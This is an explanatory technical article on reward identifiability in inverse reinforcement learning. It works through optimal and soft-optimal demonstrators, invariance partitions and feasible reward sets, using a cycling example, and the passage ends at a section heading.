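# Is Reward Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning Generic or an Edge Case?

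## What does it mean for reward ambiguity to be generic?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward, a numerical score for each step, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Engineers use the inverse method when nobody can write down a good reward by hand, and economists use the same idea to estimate preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

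One behaviour usually fits more than one reward. Suppose a woman cycles to work along the river every morning, although a shorter road exists. She may like the river, or she may be indifferent to it and hate the traffic lights on the short road. Both explanations fit every trip she has made, and they predict different behaviour only when something changes. If the city removes the lights, for example, she will stay on the river path if she likes the river, but switch to the short road if she was only avoiding the lights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting. A reward that merely reproduces past behaviour may be enough for imitation, but predicting behaviour under new conditions can require the agent's actual reward.

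Nobody disputes that reward ambiguity exists. The question is whether it arises in every instance of the inverse reinforcement learning problem, in almost every instance, or only in instances constructed to demonstrate it.

### Environment, reward and planner

An environment consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ (the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$) and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Adding a reward $R(s,a,s')$, which scores each step, makes it a Markov decision process. In narrower versions, the reward depends only on the state and action, or on the state alone, and that choice matters a good deal. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

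An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards, and the discount factor shrinks the later ones:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected total $G$ starting from state $s$. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards:

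$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr],\qquad V_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q_\pi(s,a).$$

Much of the ambiguity already comes from the sum in the square bracket, which adds the immediate reward for a step to the value of what the step leads to later. The agent chooses by the total, so an observer who sees only the choices has to separate the two parts. Cao and colleagues regard this as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

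The demonstrator is the agent the observer watches. The planner is the map from a reward to the policy the demonstrator follows, $\pi = p(R)$, including the demonstrator's biases and errors. An optimal demonstrator takes only actions that maximise expected discounted reward. A soft-optimal demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random (an entropy bonus), so it takes every action with a positive probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where $Q$ includes the future bonuses and $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. Real people have messier planners. For example, the cyclist may wrongly believe that the river path is quicker.

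### The inverse problem with unlimited data

Some ambiguity comes only from having too few observations. If the cyclist took the river on seven mornings out of ten, an observer can't tell whether her long-run rate is 70% or 60%, but could find out by watching more mornings. Cao and colleagues describe how an observer can count how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and how often each next state follows. These frequencies converge to the true policy and transition probabilities, provided every pair of state and action keeps recurring. Every pair does keep recurring if the demonstrator is soft-optimal and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. An optimal demonstrator never tries the actions it rejects, so watching it doesn't show where those actions lead. Theorists mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the observer already knows the environment.

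In the pure form of the inverse problem, the observer knows the exact environment, policy $\pi$ and planner $p$, and must find which rewards $R$ satisfy $p(R)=\pi$. The reward is identifiable if only one satisfies this equation, up to some stated harmless change such as adding a constant. Watching the agent longer can't remove any ambiguity that remains, because the observer already knows the exact policy.

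To see the difference, suppose the cyclist has one state (home, in the morning) and two actions, river and road, and returns to the same state each day. Both actions lead to the same future, so only their immediate rewards affect her choice. With $\beta = 1$, a soft-optimal cyclist chooses river over road in the ratio $\exp(r_{\text{river}} - r_{\text{road}})$. If she takes the river on 73% of mornings, the two rewards differ by about 1. The reward pairs (1, 0), (6, 5) and (−2, −3) all fit this behavior equally well, and more observations would not distinguish them. If she were strictly optimal and always took the river, the observer would learn only that the river has the higher reward, not by how much.

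### From counterexamples to a complete description

An invariance is a change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged, like adding 5 to both of the cyclist's rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) generalises this idea by treating a source of data as a function $f$ from rewards to data. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are in the same cell exactly when $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. Every possible reward belongs to exactly one cell, and the cells together are called the invariance partition. A learner with unlimited data can find the cell that contains the true reward, but can't tell which reward in that cell is the true one.

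In the toy cyclist example, each reward function is a point in a plane, with the reward for the river route on one axis and the reward for the road on the other. If the cyclist is soft-optimal, the cells of the partition are parallel diagonal lines, one for each possible difference between the two rewards. If she is optimal and mixes the routes only when they tie, there are three cells: the half-plane where the river has the higher reward, the half-plane where the road does, and the line between them. The soft-optimal cyclist's behavior reveals more about her reward function, because how often she makes a mistake depends on how much reward she loses by it.

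A single pair of rewards that fit the same data proves ambiguity, but it shows only that one cell has at least two members, so it is still worth working out whole cells. Even a method that generates infinitely many examples can miss part of a cell. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, never changes which policies are optimal, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. Along any path the additions cancel, except for a term $-\Phi(s_0)$ that depends only on the starting state, so no choice can affect it. Every reward therefore shares its optimal policies with infinitely many others, in every environment. But as Cao and colleagues point out, potential shaping does not produce all the rewards that share an optimal policy in one fixed environment.

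A theorem about the partition needs to be an "if and only if" statement, showing that certain changes to the reward preserve the data and that no others do. Without the second part, nobody can call an ambiguity mild, because a list of harmless changes doesn't rule out harmful ones that also preserve the data. If all the rewards in a cell differ only by a constant, an engineer who wants to compute good actions in a continuing task can use any of them. But if the cell contains both a reward and its negative, choosing the wrong one can produce actions that minimize the true reward.

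Skalse and colleagues apply the same kind of partition to the uses of a reward. Computing an optimal policy, for example, is also a function of the reward, so it has its own partition. Ambiguity in the data is harmless for a given use when every cell of the data's partition lies inside a single cell of the use's partition.

### Universal, generic and edge case

A property is universal if it holds in every case, generic if it holds in all cases except a set of measure zero, and an edge case if it holds only on such a set. For example, every two-by-two matrix with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$ has a determinant, $ad-bc$, so having a determinant is universal. The matrix has an inverse unless its determinant is zero, which happens only on a set of measure zero, so having an inverse is generic and being singular (having no inverse) is an edge case.

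Measure zero means zero volume. The four entries of a 2×2 matrix make a point in four-dimensional space, and the singular matrices form a three-dimensional surface there, which has no volume, just as a two-dimensional surface has none in three-dimensional space. A matrix whose entries are drawn at random from a distribution with a density is therefore singular with probability zero, even though infinitely many singular matrices exist.

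Mathematicians also call a property generic if it holds on an open and dense set. The set of invertible matrices is open because a small enough change to an invertible matrix leaves it invertible, and dense because an arbitrarily small change can make a singular matrix invertible. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ has determinant zero, but changing the 4 to 4.001 makes the determinant 0.001. The two senses of "generic" can differ in unusual cases, since an open and dense set of numbers may have a tiny total length, but they agree when the exceptions are the solutions of a polynomial equation like $ad-bc=0$. Conditions for identifying a reward often have this form because they require some matrix built from the transition probabilities to have full rank.

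Many properties fit none of the three labels. For example, half of all square matrices, roughly speaking, have a positive determinant. Showing that reward ambiguity is not universal therefore does not show that it is rare.

### Generic among what?

A property can be generic only within some space of cases, which here can be environments, rewards, policies or planners. A single example can prove that some environment has a second reward that fits, but the far stronger claim that every environment has one needs an argument that covers them all.

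For soft-optimal demonstrators, the stronger claim is true, at least when the reward may depend freely on state and action. Cao and colleagues prove that in any environment, any policy that gives every action some probability fits a family of rewards with one free number per state, so no single environment is enough to identify the reward.

When the reward depends only on the state, how ambiguous it is depends on the environment. In some environments, all actions in a given state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The demonstrator's actions then can't affect its reward, so a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses evenly among them whatever its reward function, and its behaviour reveals nothing about that function. Such environments are an edge case because they require transition probabilities to be exactly equal, but within them the ambiguity affects every reward function.

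The same case can be generic when counted over rewards but an edge case when counted over policies. Rawat and Rust note that generically a single action is best in each state, since a tie requires two totals to match exactly. Almost every reward therefore leads an optimal demonstrator to a deterministic policy, one that never mixes actions. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so they have zero volume among all policies.

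An unusual rival should also be kept apart from an unusual problem. Cao and colleagues mention the "pathological" reward that is constant everywhere. It makes every action optimal, so it fits any optimal demonstrator. Constant rewards are an edge case among rewards, but this rival turns up in every environment and for every policy, and the ambiguity it causes is universal. Banning it does not help much either. A reward of one unit for each action the demonstrator takes, and nothing for the rest, also makes the observed policy optimal, and the full set of fitting rewards is a whole cone. (Cao and colleagues let the payment vary freely from state to state, which goes too far: if one state pays 1 and another pays 100, it can be worth using an unobserved action to get from the first to the second.)

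Genericity is harder to define for planners, because a planner is a function defined on all rewards and the set of such functions has no natural notion of volume. "Almost all planners" therefore has no agreed meaning. Results about unknown planners, including the no-free-lunch theorem, rely instead on there being some planner that connects a given reward to the observed behaviour.

### How the question arose

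Control theorists studied the inverse problem before machine learning researchers did. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion "function or functions" would make a given policy optimal under given constraints, and they solved some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost. Cao and colleagues begin their history of the problem with Kalman.

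Economists began studying the problem in the 1970s. By 1994 John Rust had stated a non-identification result for models in which people choose repeatedly among a few options, such as working or retiring. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, describe it as the finding that these models are "generically not identified". Their own theorem is stronger. For any choice of discount factor, distribution of the unseen shocks to people's preferences, and present and future utilities for one reference option, exactly one set of current utilities for the other options fits the data. A different choice gives another set that fits equally well. This holds for every data set their model allows, so the claim is universal in the sense above, and it also shows how large the ambiguity is. They call two explanations that predict the same choices "observationally equivalent",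 and grouping explanations this way gives the invariance partition.

In machine learning, Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. They called this set's large size "degeneracy" and proposed heuristics for choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives most clearly. These heuristics select a reward from the set but don't make the set smaller.

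The two traditions have since arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities, but they explain it differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, people optimise strictly and look random only because the observer cannot see everything they see. In the machine-learning version, the demonstrator directly prefers to mix its actions.

### Real environments are not random draws

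A theorem about almost all environments may not hold for the ones people use, because nobody picks environments at random. In a sliding puzzle, and in much software, every transition probability is 0 or 1, and such environments have measure zero among all possible transition probabilities. Rewards can be just as special, as in chess, where a win gives 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The best action is generically unique, but not in a popular example where a robot crosses an empty square grid towards a goal up and to the right. Going right first and going up first take equally many steps, so the two tie exactly if only the number of steps counts. The symmetries, walls and dead ends that people build into environments are exact coincidences of the kind that a measure-zero argument excludes.

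Closeness to the exceptional set also matters. The matrix with 4.001 in its corner is invertible, but its inverse has entries in the thousands, so an error of 0.001 in the data can shift the answer by 4. The reward counts as identifiable because the error disappears with unlimited data, but with a few hundred observations, an environment that close to the exceptional set may be about as uninformative as one inside it.

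## What does a perfectly optimal demonstrator reveal?

An optimal demonstrator never takes an action when a better one is available. Each observed action therefore gives the observer a comparison: no other action in that state would have led to a higher total. For rewards that depend only on the state, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* collects these comparisons into a system of linear inequalities. An observed policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

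$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Here $R$ lists the rewards the agent collects on arriving in each of the $n$ states. Row $s$ of the matrix $P_a$ holds the probabilities of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_\pi$ does the same for the action that $\pi$ takes there. The inverse equals $I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\dots$, which adds up discounted future visits to each state. Multiplying it by $R$ gives the discounted total an agent collects by arriving in a state and following $\pi$ from then on. Multiplying that total by $P_a$ averages it over the states $a$ can lead to. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the result is the Q-value of $a$. Each inequality therefore compares taking $\pi$'s action once with taking $a$ once, following $\pi$ afterwards in both cases. Checking single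 deviations is enough because a policy that no single deviation improves is optimal.

Suppose an agent can stay in its room or switch to the other one each day, and its reward depends only on the room. If it moves to room 2 and stays there, the inequalities reduce to $R_2\ge R_1$. If it switches every day, they reduce to $R_1=R_2$. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the switching agent as an example of a policy for which the set of compatible rewards has zero volume.

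Every inequality has zero on its right-hand side, so if two rewards satisfy all of them, their sum and any positive multiple of either do too. The rewards that satisfy the inequalities therefore form a convex cone. Every constant reward, including zero, belongs to this cone, because the rows of $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ both sum to 1 and the constant cancels.

### Is the constant reward the whole problem?

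Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity about the reward to three causes. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. Second, adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the optimal behaviour in any environment. Third, two rewards that create different incentives may still have the same optimal policy in the environment at hand.

They regard the first two causes as superficial. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only by shifting and rescaling, which doesn't change the agent's incentives, so an algorithm may return either. They also accept that an algorithm may fail to recognise a constant reward. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent, so it may behave exactly like an agent with real preferences. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some agents that have preferences. They concentrate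 on the third cause, which they try to remove by observing the same agent in several environments.

Even so, reward ambiguity might be an edge case within a single environment, once we set aside added constants and the choice of units. Sometimes no other ambiguity remains. For the agent that settles in room 2, fixing the lowest reward at 0 and the highest at 1 leaves only the reward (0, 1), apart from the constant reward, but that example is very small.

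### Almost every reward has others all around it

Now let the reward depend on both state and action, so that with $n$ states and $k$ actions it consists of $nk$ numbers. The following derivation, which is elementary rather than a published theorem, shows why ties are as rare as Rawat and Rust say. Suppose that actions $a$ and $b$ tie for best in state $s$. Some optimal policy $\pi$ takes $b$ there, and the tie means that

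$$R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s')=V_\pi(s).$$

Since $\pi$ never takes $a$ in $s$, the values $V_\pi$ do not depend on $R(s,a)$, so $R(s,a)$ appears only once in the equation, with coefficient 1. Whatever the other rewards are, only one value of $R(s,a)$ produces the tie, which means the rewards that satisfy the equation form a flat surface with no volume. There are finitely many choices of $\pi$, $s$ and $a$, so all these surfaces together still have no volume. Therefore, in every environment, almost every reward function on states and actions has exactly one optimal policy.

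*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses a similar argument about flat surfaces for rewards that depend only on states. The conclusion has to be slightly weaker for these rewards, because two actions with identical consequences always tie. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that almost every such reward has a unique optimal pattern of discounted state visits, though several policies may produce it.

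A unique optimal policy $\pi$ stays optimal under small changes to the reward. Let $\delta$ be the smallest gap, over all states, between the Q-value of the chosen action and that of any other action. If every entry of the reward changes by less than $\varepsilon$, the Q-values of $\pi$ change by less than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and each gap shrinks by less than twice that. The policy therefore remains optimal as long as $\varepsilon\le\delta(1-\gamma)/2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=1$, each of the $nk$ reward entries can change independently by less than 0.05 without changing the demonstrator's behavior.

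The fitting rewards thus fill a solid region with $nk$ dimensions. Rewards under which another action ties with one in $\pi$ form only the boundary of this region, because, as *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves, adding a small bonus for each action in $\pi$ turns any reward that makes $\pi$ optimal into one that makes it uniquely optimal.

Constants and scaling account for two of these dimensions. A critic could also set aside potential shaping, which has $n$ dimensions and already includes the constants. Scaling adds one more, which leaves $nk-n-1$ dimensions of ambiguity. With 10 states and 4 actions, 29 of the 40 dimensions remain. If the demonstrator has at least two actions, $nk-n-1$ is zero only when there is one state and two actions.

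Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same exception. They prove that in every other environment, there are two rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently. For rewards on state and action, counting dimensions shows that almost every reward belongs to such a pair. So the ambiguity is generic for an optimal demonstrator in one environment, and it doesn't depend on the constant reward.

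### One state, with two or three actions

The exception is easiest to see with the cyclist from the first section, who has one state and two actions. Her cone is the half-plane where the river has the higher reward. Ignoring constants leaves only the difference between the two rewards, which must be positive. Ignoring units as well makes all positive differences equivalent, so only a single point remains.

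Adding a tram makes three options, so each reward function is a point in three-dimensional space. The reward functions that make the river best form a wedge, whose edge is the line of rewards that are equal for all three options. Each option has such a wedge, and the three wedges meet along this line and divide the space equally.

| Options | Rewards that make the river best | Ignoring constants | Ignoring units too |
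|---|---|---|---|
| River, road | Half-plane | Half-line | One point |
| River, road, tram | Wedge | Sector of 120° | Arc of 120° |

Different points on the arc correspond to real differences in what she wants. With rewards of (10, 9, 0) for river, road and tram, she barely prefers the river to the road and dislikes the tram. With (10, 0, 9), she barely prefers the river to the tram and dislikes the road. She takes the river every morning in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only when the river floods and she has to choose between the road and the tram.

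A tie between actions would be more informative. If she sometimes takes the river and sometimes the road, but never the tram, and the observer knows that she is strictly optimal, then the river and the road must have equal rewards and the tram a lower one. The rewards must therefore be (1, 1, 0), up to an added constant and a choice of units. Such ties are edge cases among reward functions, and Skalse and Abate, who give this example with one state and three actions, call them "marginal".

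### At most 20 bits

Counting policies also shows how little an optimal demonstrator reveals. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so with $n$ states and $k$ actions there are at most $k^n$ policies, and learning which one the demonstrator follows provides at most $n\log_2 k$ bits of information. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is about a million policies and 20 bits. The reward has 40 entries, one for each state-action pair, and recording each on a scale with only ten levels would take about 133 bits.

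All $k^n$ policies can occur, because *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that in any environment, each deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some reward. But the observer gets the full 20 bits only if all the policies are equally likely beforehand, and usually they aren't. Lazzati and Metelli consider an environment with two states and two actions, in which the agent can stay in the first state or move to the second, which it can't leave. They draw each of the four rewards uniformly between −1 and 1 and let $\gamma$ approach 1. One of the four policies is then optimal for a sixth of the rewards. The same calculation gives a sixth, a third and a third for the others, so the policy provides about 1.92 bits on average instead of 2.

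The limit also applies to anything else the observer could learn from the policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy can carry $n\log m$ bits about its environment, where $m$ is the number of actions. An observer who sees only the policy, and knows neither the environment nor the reward, has the same 20 bits in total for both.

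### All the rewards that fit

The inequalities test whether a given reward fits. It's also possible to write down every reward that fits, by working backwards from the values. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state, and any penalty $c(s,a)$ that is zero for the optimal actions and positive for the others. Then set

$$R(s,a)=\Psi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Psi(s')-c(s,a).$$

$\Psi(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ under this new reward, and $c(s,a)$ is the loss from taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. Skalse and colleagues call a change from one such reward to another an optimality-preserving transformation, and prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if such a transformation connects them. If the reward also depends on the next state, the formula applies to its average over next states, and successor redistribution gives further freedom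 in choosing the reward.

The first two terms are potential shaping with a different sign convention. Potential shaping alone doesn't generate the whole set because it leaves out the penalties. When each state has one optimal action, there are $n$ values and $n(k-1)$ penalties to choose, for a total of $nk$, the number of entries in the reward. The observer learns which penalties are positive, but not how large they are.

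The theorem assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. Suppose instead that the cyclist always takes the river route when it ties with the road. Her behaviour is still optimal, but an observer can't distinguish a tie from a strict preference. Skalse and Abate prove that the full set of optimal policies can't be identified when an optimal demonstrator leaves out some of the tied actions.

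*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the fitting rewards geometrically. It represents a policy by the discounted share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. All achievable shares together form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in the same space. The best policy is the point of the solid that lies furthest in that direction. A sharp corner is the furthest point for a wide range of directions, and these directions form the cone. If a demonstrator mixes two tied actions, its policy lies on an edge between corners, where far fewer directions fit.

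Researchers now often study this whole "feasible set" rather than look for a single answer. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines it for suboptimal experts too, and notes that many rewards remain in it even when the expert's policy is known exactly. Kim and colleagues combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how much reward it loses, and keep only the rewards compatible with all the limits. In one experiment, on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting shortcuts, each demonstrator knew about only one shortcut. On average, the truly optimal policy scored 0.389 below the best possible score under the learned reward with one demonstrator, and 0.043 below it with 20. This is good progress towards rewards under which the right policy is optimal, but it isn't convergence to the true reward, because even a shortfall of zero would only place the learned reward somewhere in the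 optimal demonstrator's cone.

### States the demonstrator never visits

So far the observer has known the demonstrator's action in every state. But even long recordings show the demonstrator's actions only in the states it visits. Skalse and colleagues therefore prove a second version of their theorem, in which the optimal actions are fixed in visited states and can be anything elsewhere.

The reward in unvisited states is then almost unconstrained, but the reward for the step into them must be low enough to offset any gain from going there. Suppose the cyclist passes the turning to a village every day and never takes it, and her usual route is worth 0 from that point on, with $\gamma=0.9$. The village could give a reward of 10 a day forever, which is worth 100 on arrival and 90 at the turning, provided that the reward for taking the turning is −90 or lower. The village could also have a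 very negative reward, with a reward of 0 for taking the turning. Even an unlimited record of her rides would be consistent with both possibilities.

Many optimal policies visit only a small part of their environment. The count of 20 bits was for an observer who sees the demonstrator act in all 10 states. If the demonstrator settles into a route through 3 of them, its actions along the route carry at most 6 bits, plus any information from the choice of route.

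### Why maximum-margin rules add no evidence

An algorithm that has to return one reward needs a rule for choosing it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* chooses the reward that maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. Doubling a reward doubles these gaps, so the size of the reward's entries has to be limited to stop the sum from growing without bound. The rule also subtracts $\lambda$ times the sum of the entries' absolute values, to favour simple rewards with many zeros. The resulting problem is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present a variant that adds up the gaps between the observed action and all the other actions, not just the next best.

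For the cyclist with three options, the next-best rule's answer depends on $\lambda$, a setting the engineer chooses, even though her behaviour stays the same. Let each reward lie between −1 and 1. With $\lambda=0.2$, the rule picks (1, −1, −1), and with $\lambda=0.7$ it picks (1, 0, 0), which is the same reward rescaled and shifted. With $\lambda=1.5$ it picks (0, 0, 0), under which she is indifferent among the options. The rule also never returns a reward under which the road is nearly as good as the river and the tram is terrible, although that reward fits her behaviour just as well.

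The observed policy has probability 1 under every reward inside the cone. The data therefore can't distinguish between these rewards, and any preference among them must come from prior assumptions. If those assumptions are right, for instance because the demonstrator's real reward is sparse, the rule may well find a reward close to the real one, but the observed behaviour doesn't show whether the assumptions are right.

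There are still practical reasons to want a large margin. If a reward's entries are slightly wrong, the observed policy stays optimal when the reward is deep inside the cone, but may not when it is on the boundary. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only the inequalities may return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties. They avoid this by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy. Lazzati and Metelli class margin maximisation as a heuristic whose justification comes mainly from imitation. Imitation may not require the true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) show that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

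Averaging over the cone avoids favouring a single corner of it. Lazzati and Metelli define a bounded part of the cone that gives every deterministic policy the same volume, and calculate its average exactly. In states the demonstrator visits, the average reward is 1 for the action it took and 0 for every other action, after a change of units. When they try this reward in a ten-by-ten grid where the arrow actions move the agent in the opposite direction from before, the resulting policy still largely repeats the demonstrator's old actions.

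## Does a demonstrator who makes random errors reveal the reward?

Random errors reveal information about the reward if errors that lose more reward are rarer and the observer knows how their frequency depends on the loss. When the cyclist was optimal, only a flood could distinguish the rewards (10, 9, 0) and (10, 0, 9) for river, road and tram. If she is soft-optimal with $\beta=1$, under the first reward she takes the river on 73% of mornings, the road on 27%, and the tram about once in 30,000. Under the second, the frequencies of the road and the tram are swapped, so an observer will usually know which reward she has within a couple of weeks.

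The logarithms of the frequencies give the size of each difference:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s)=\beta\,[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)].$$

Economists call this step Hotz–Miller inversion (Kang 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). With 10 states and 4 actions, an optimal policy provides at most 20 bits, while a noisy one provides three independent differences per state, or 30 real numbers in total. The observer needs to know $\beta$ to use them. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ does not change how often the demonstrator takes each action, so if $\beta$ is unknown, the observer also cannot determine the reward's scale.

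These numbers are differences between Q-values, though, and a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Unless all actions lead to the same future, as the cyclist's do, the observer still has to separate the two.

### Two models of noisy choice

The soft-optimal demonstrator's bonus is $\lambda=1/\beta$ times the entropy of its choices, $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero when it always takes the same action and reaches $\log k$ when it picks evenly among $k$ actions. Three equations describe the result:

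$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}.$$

The expression for $V$ is a smoothed maximum. It is at least the largest Q-value in the state and exceeds it by at most $\lambda\log k$.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator uses the same exponential rule but applies it to the ordinary optimal Q-values. It therefore values each action as if it would act optimally from then on, even though it will keep making random errors.

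The two models can predict different behavior from the same reward. Suppose the cyclist has to cross one of two bridges and then choose a path. The north bridge leads to two equally pleasant paths, while the south bridge leads to one path that is just as pleasant and another that gives 10 less reward. Let $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The best path is equally good on both sides, so a Boltzmann-rational cyclist uses each bridge half the time. A soft-optimal cyclist gets an entropy bonus of $\log 2\approx0.69$ for mixing the two good paths beyond the north bridge and almost none beyond the south bridge, so she goes north on 65% of mornings. An observer who assumed she was Boltzmann-rational would conclude from the 65% that the north bridge was worth 0.62 more.

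### Every reward that fits

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, Cao and colleagues found a formula for all the rewards that fit. Take any environment and any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability. Then choose any number $v(s)$ for each state and set

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

This reward makes $\pi$ soft-optimal, with $v$ as its value function, and every reward that makes $\pi$ soft-optimal has this form. The proof takes three steps.

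1. *Every fitting reward has this form.* Suppose $R$ makes $\pi$ soft-optimal, and let $V$ be its value function. Taking logarithms in the equation for $\pi$ gives $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Replacing $Q$ by the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, and solving for $R$, gives the formula with $v=V$.

2. *Any $v$ solves the value equation.* Now choose $v$ freely and define $R$ by the formula. If $v$ were the value function, the terms for the next state would cancel and leave $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. The smoothed maximum of these Q-values is $v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities add up to 1.

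3. *There is no other solution.* Suppose two solutions of the value equation differ by $D$ in the state where they differ most. Their Q-values then differ by at most $\gamma D$. A smoothed maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so the two solutions differ by at most $\gamma D$ everywhere. Since $\gamma<1$, $D$ must be zero. The value function is therefore $v$, and the soft-optimal policy is $e^{(Q-v)/\lambda}=\pi$.

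(The third step follows Kang; Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion through Jensen's inequality.)

The proof works for any transition probabilities and requires only that the policy give every action positive probability, so that its logarithm is finite. The formula therefore holds in sliding puzzles and symmetric grids as well as in randomly drawn environments. A soft-optimal demonstrator with finite rewards takes every action with positive probability, so the formula applies to all soft-optimal behaviour.

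It also follows that every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward. Someone who walks into a wall on a third of all attempts has a reward that explains it perfectly. The same is true of the Boltzmann-rational model. A short calculation, elementary rather than a published theorem, gives its fitting rewards by replacing $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ in the formula with

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_b\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

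With these rewards, the best action in state $s$ has an optimal Q-value of $v(s)$, and the exponential rule returns $\pi$. Both models can fit any such policy exactly, so no amount of watching a demonstrator in one environment can show which model is right.

### How many numbers remain free

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies $k-1$ independent numbers per state, or $n(k-1)$ in all. That leaves $nk-n(k-1)=n$ free numbers, which are the $n$ values $v(s)$.

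One of them only adds a constant to the reward. If $v$ is the same number $c$ in every state, the formula adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to each entry. With a single state, $v$ has only one value, so the cyclist's behaviour in the first section fixed her reward up to a constant.

With two or more states, the reward is always ambiguous by more than a constant. Any $v$ that is not constant changes the reward by $v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$. In the state where $v$ is highest, this change is at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the highest value, because no next state has a higher value. In the state where $v$ is lowest, the change is at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the lowest value. The two changes differ, so the new reward is not the old one plus a constant. For soft-optimal demonstrators and rewards on state and action, this ambiguity therefore exists in every environment with at least two states.

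A soft-optimal demonstrator leaves much less ambiguity than an optimal one. With 10 states and 4 actions, the rewards that fit an optimal policy usually fill a solid 40-dimensional region. Those that fit a soft-optimal policy form a flat 10-dimensional surface with no volume, so a reward drawn at random has zero probability of landing on it. The rewards on this surface differ only by potential shaping, with $\Phi=-v$ averaged over the next state, so they all have the same optimal policies in the observed environment.

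A tie between two actions made an optimal demonstrator unusually informative, but a soft-optimal demonstrator is equally informative whatever the reward. In a given environment, the surfaces of rewards that fit different soft-optimal policies are all parallel and have the same dimension.

### One policy in two rooms

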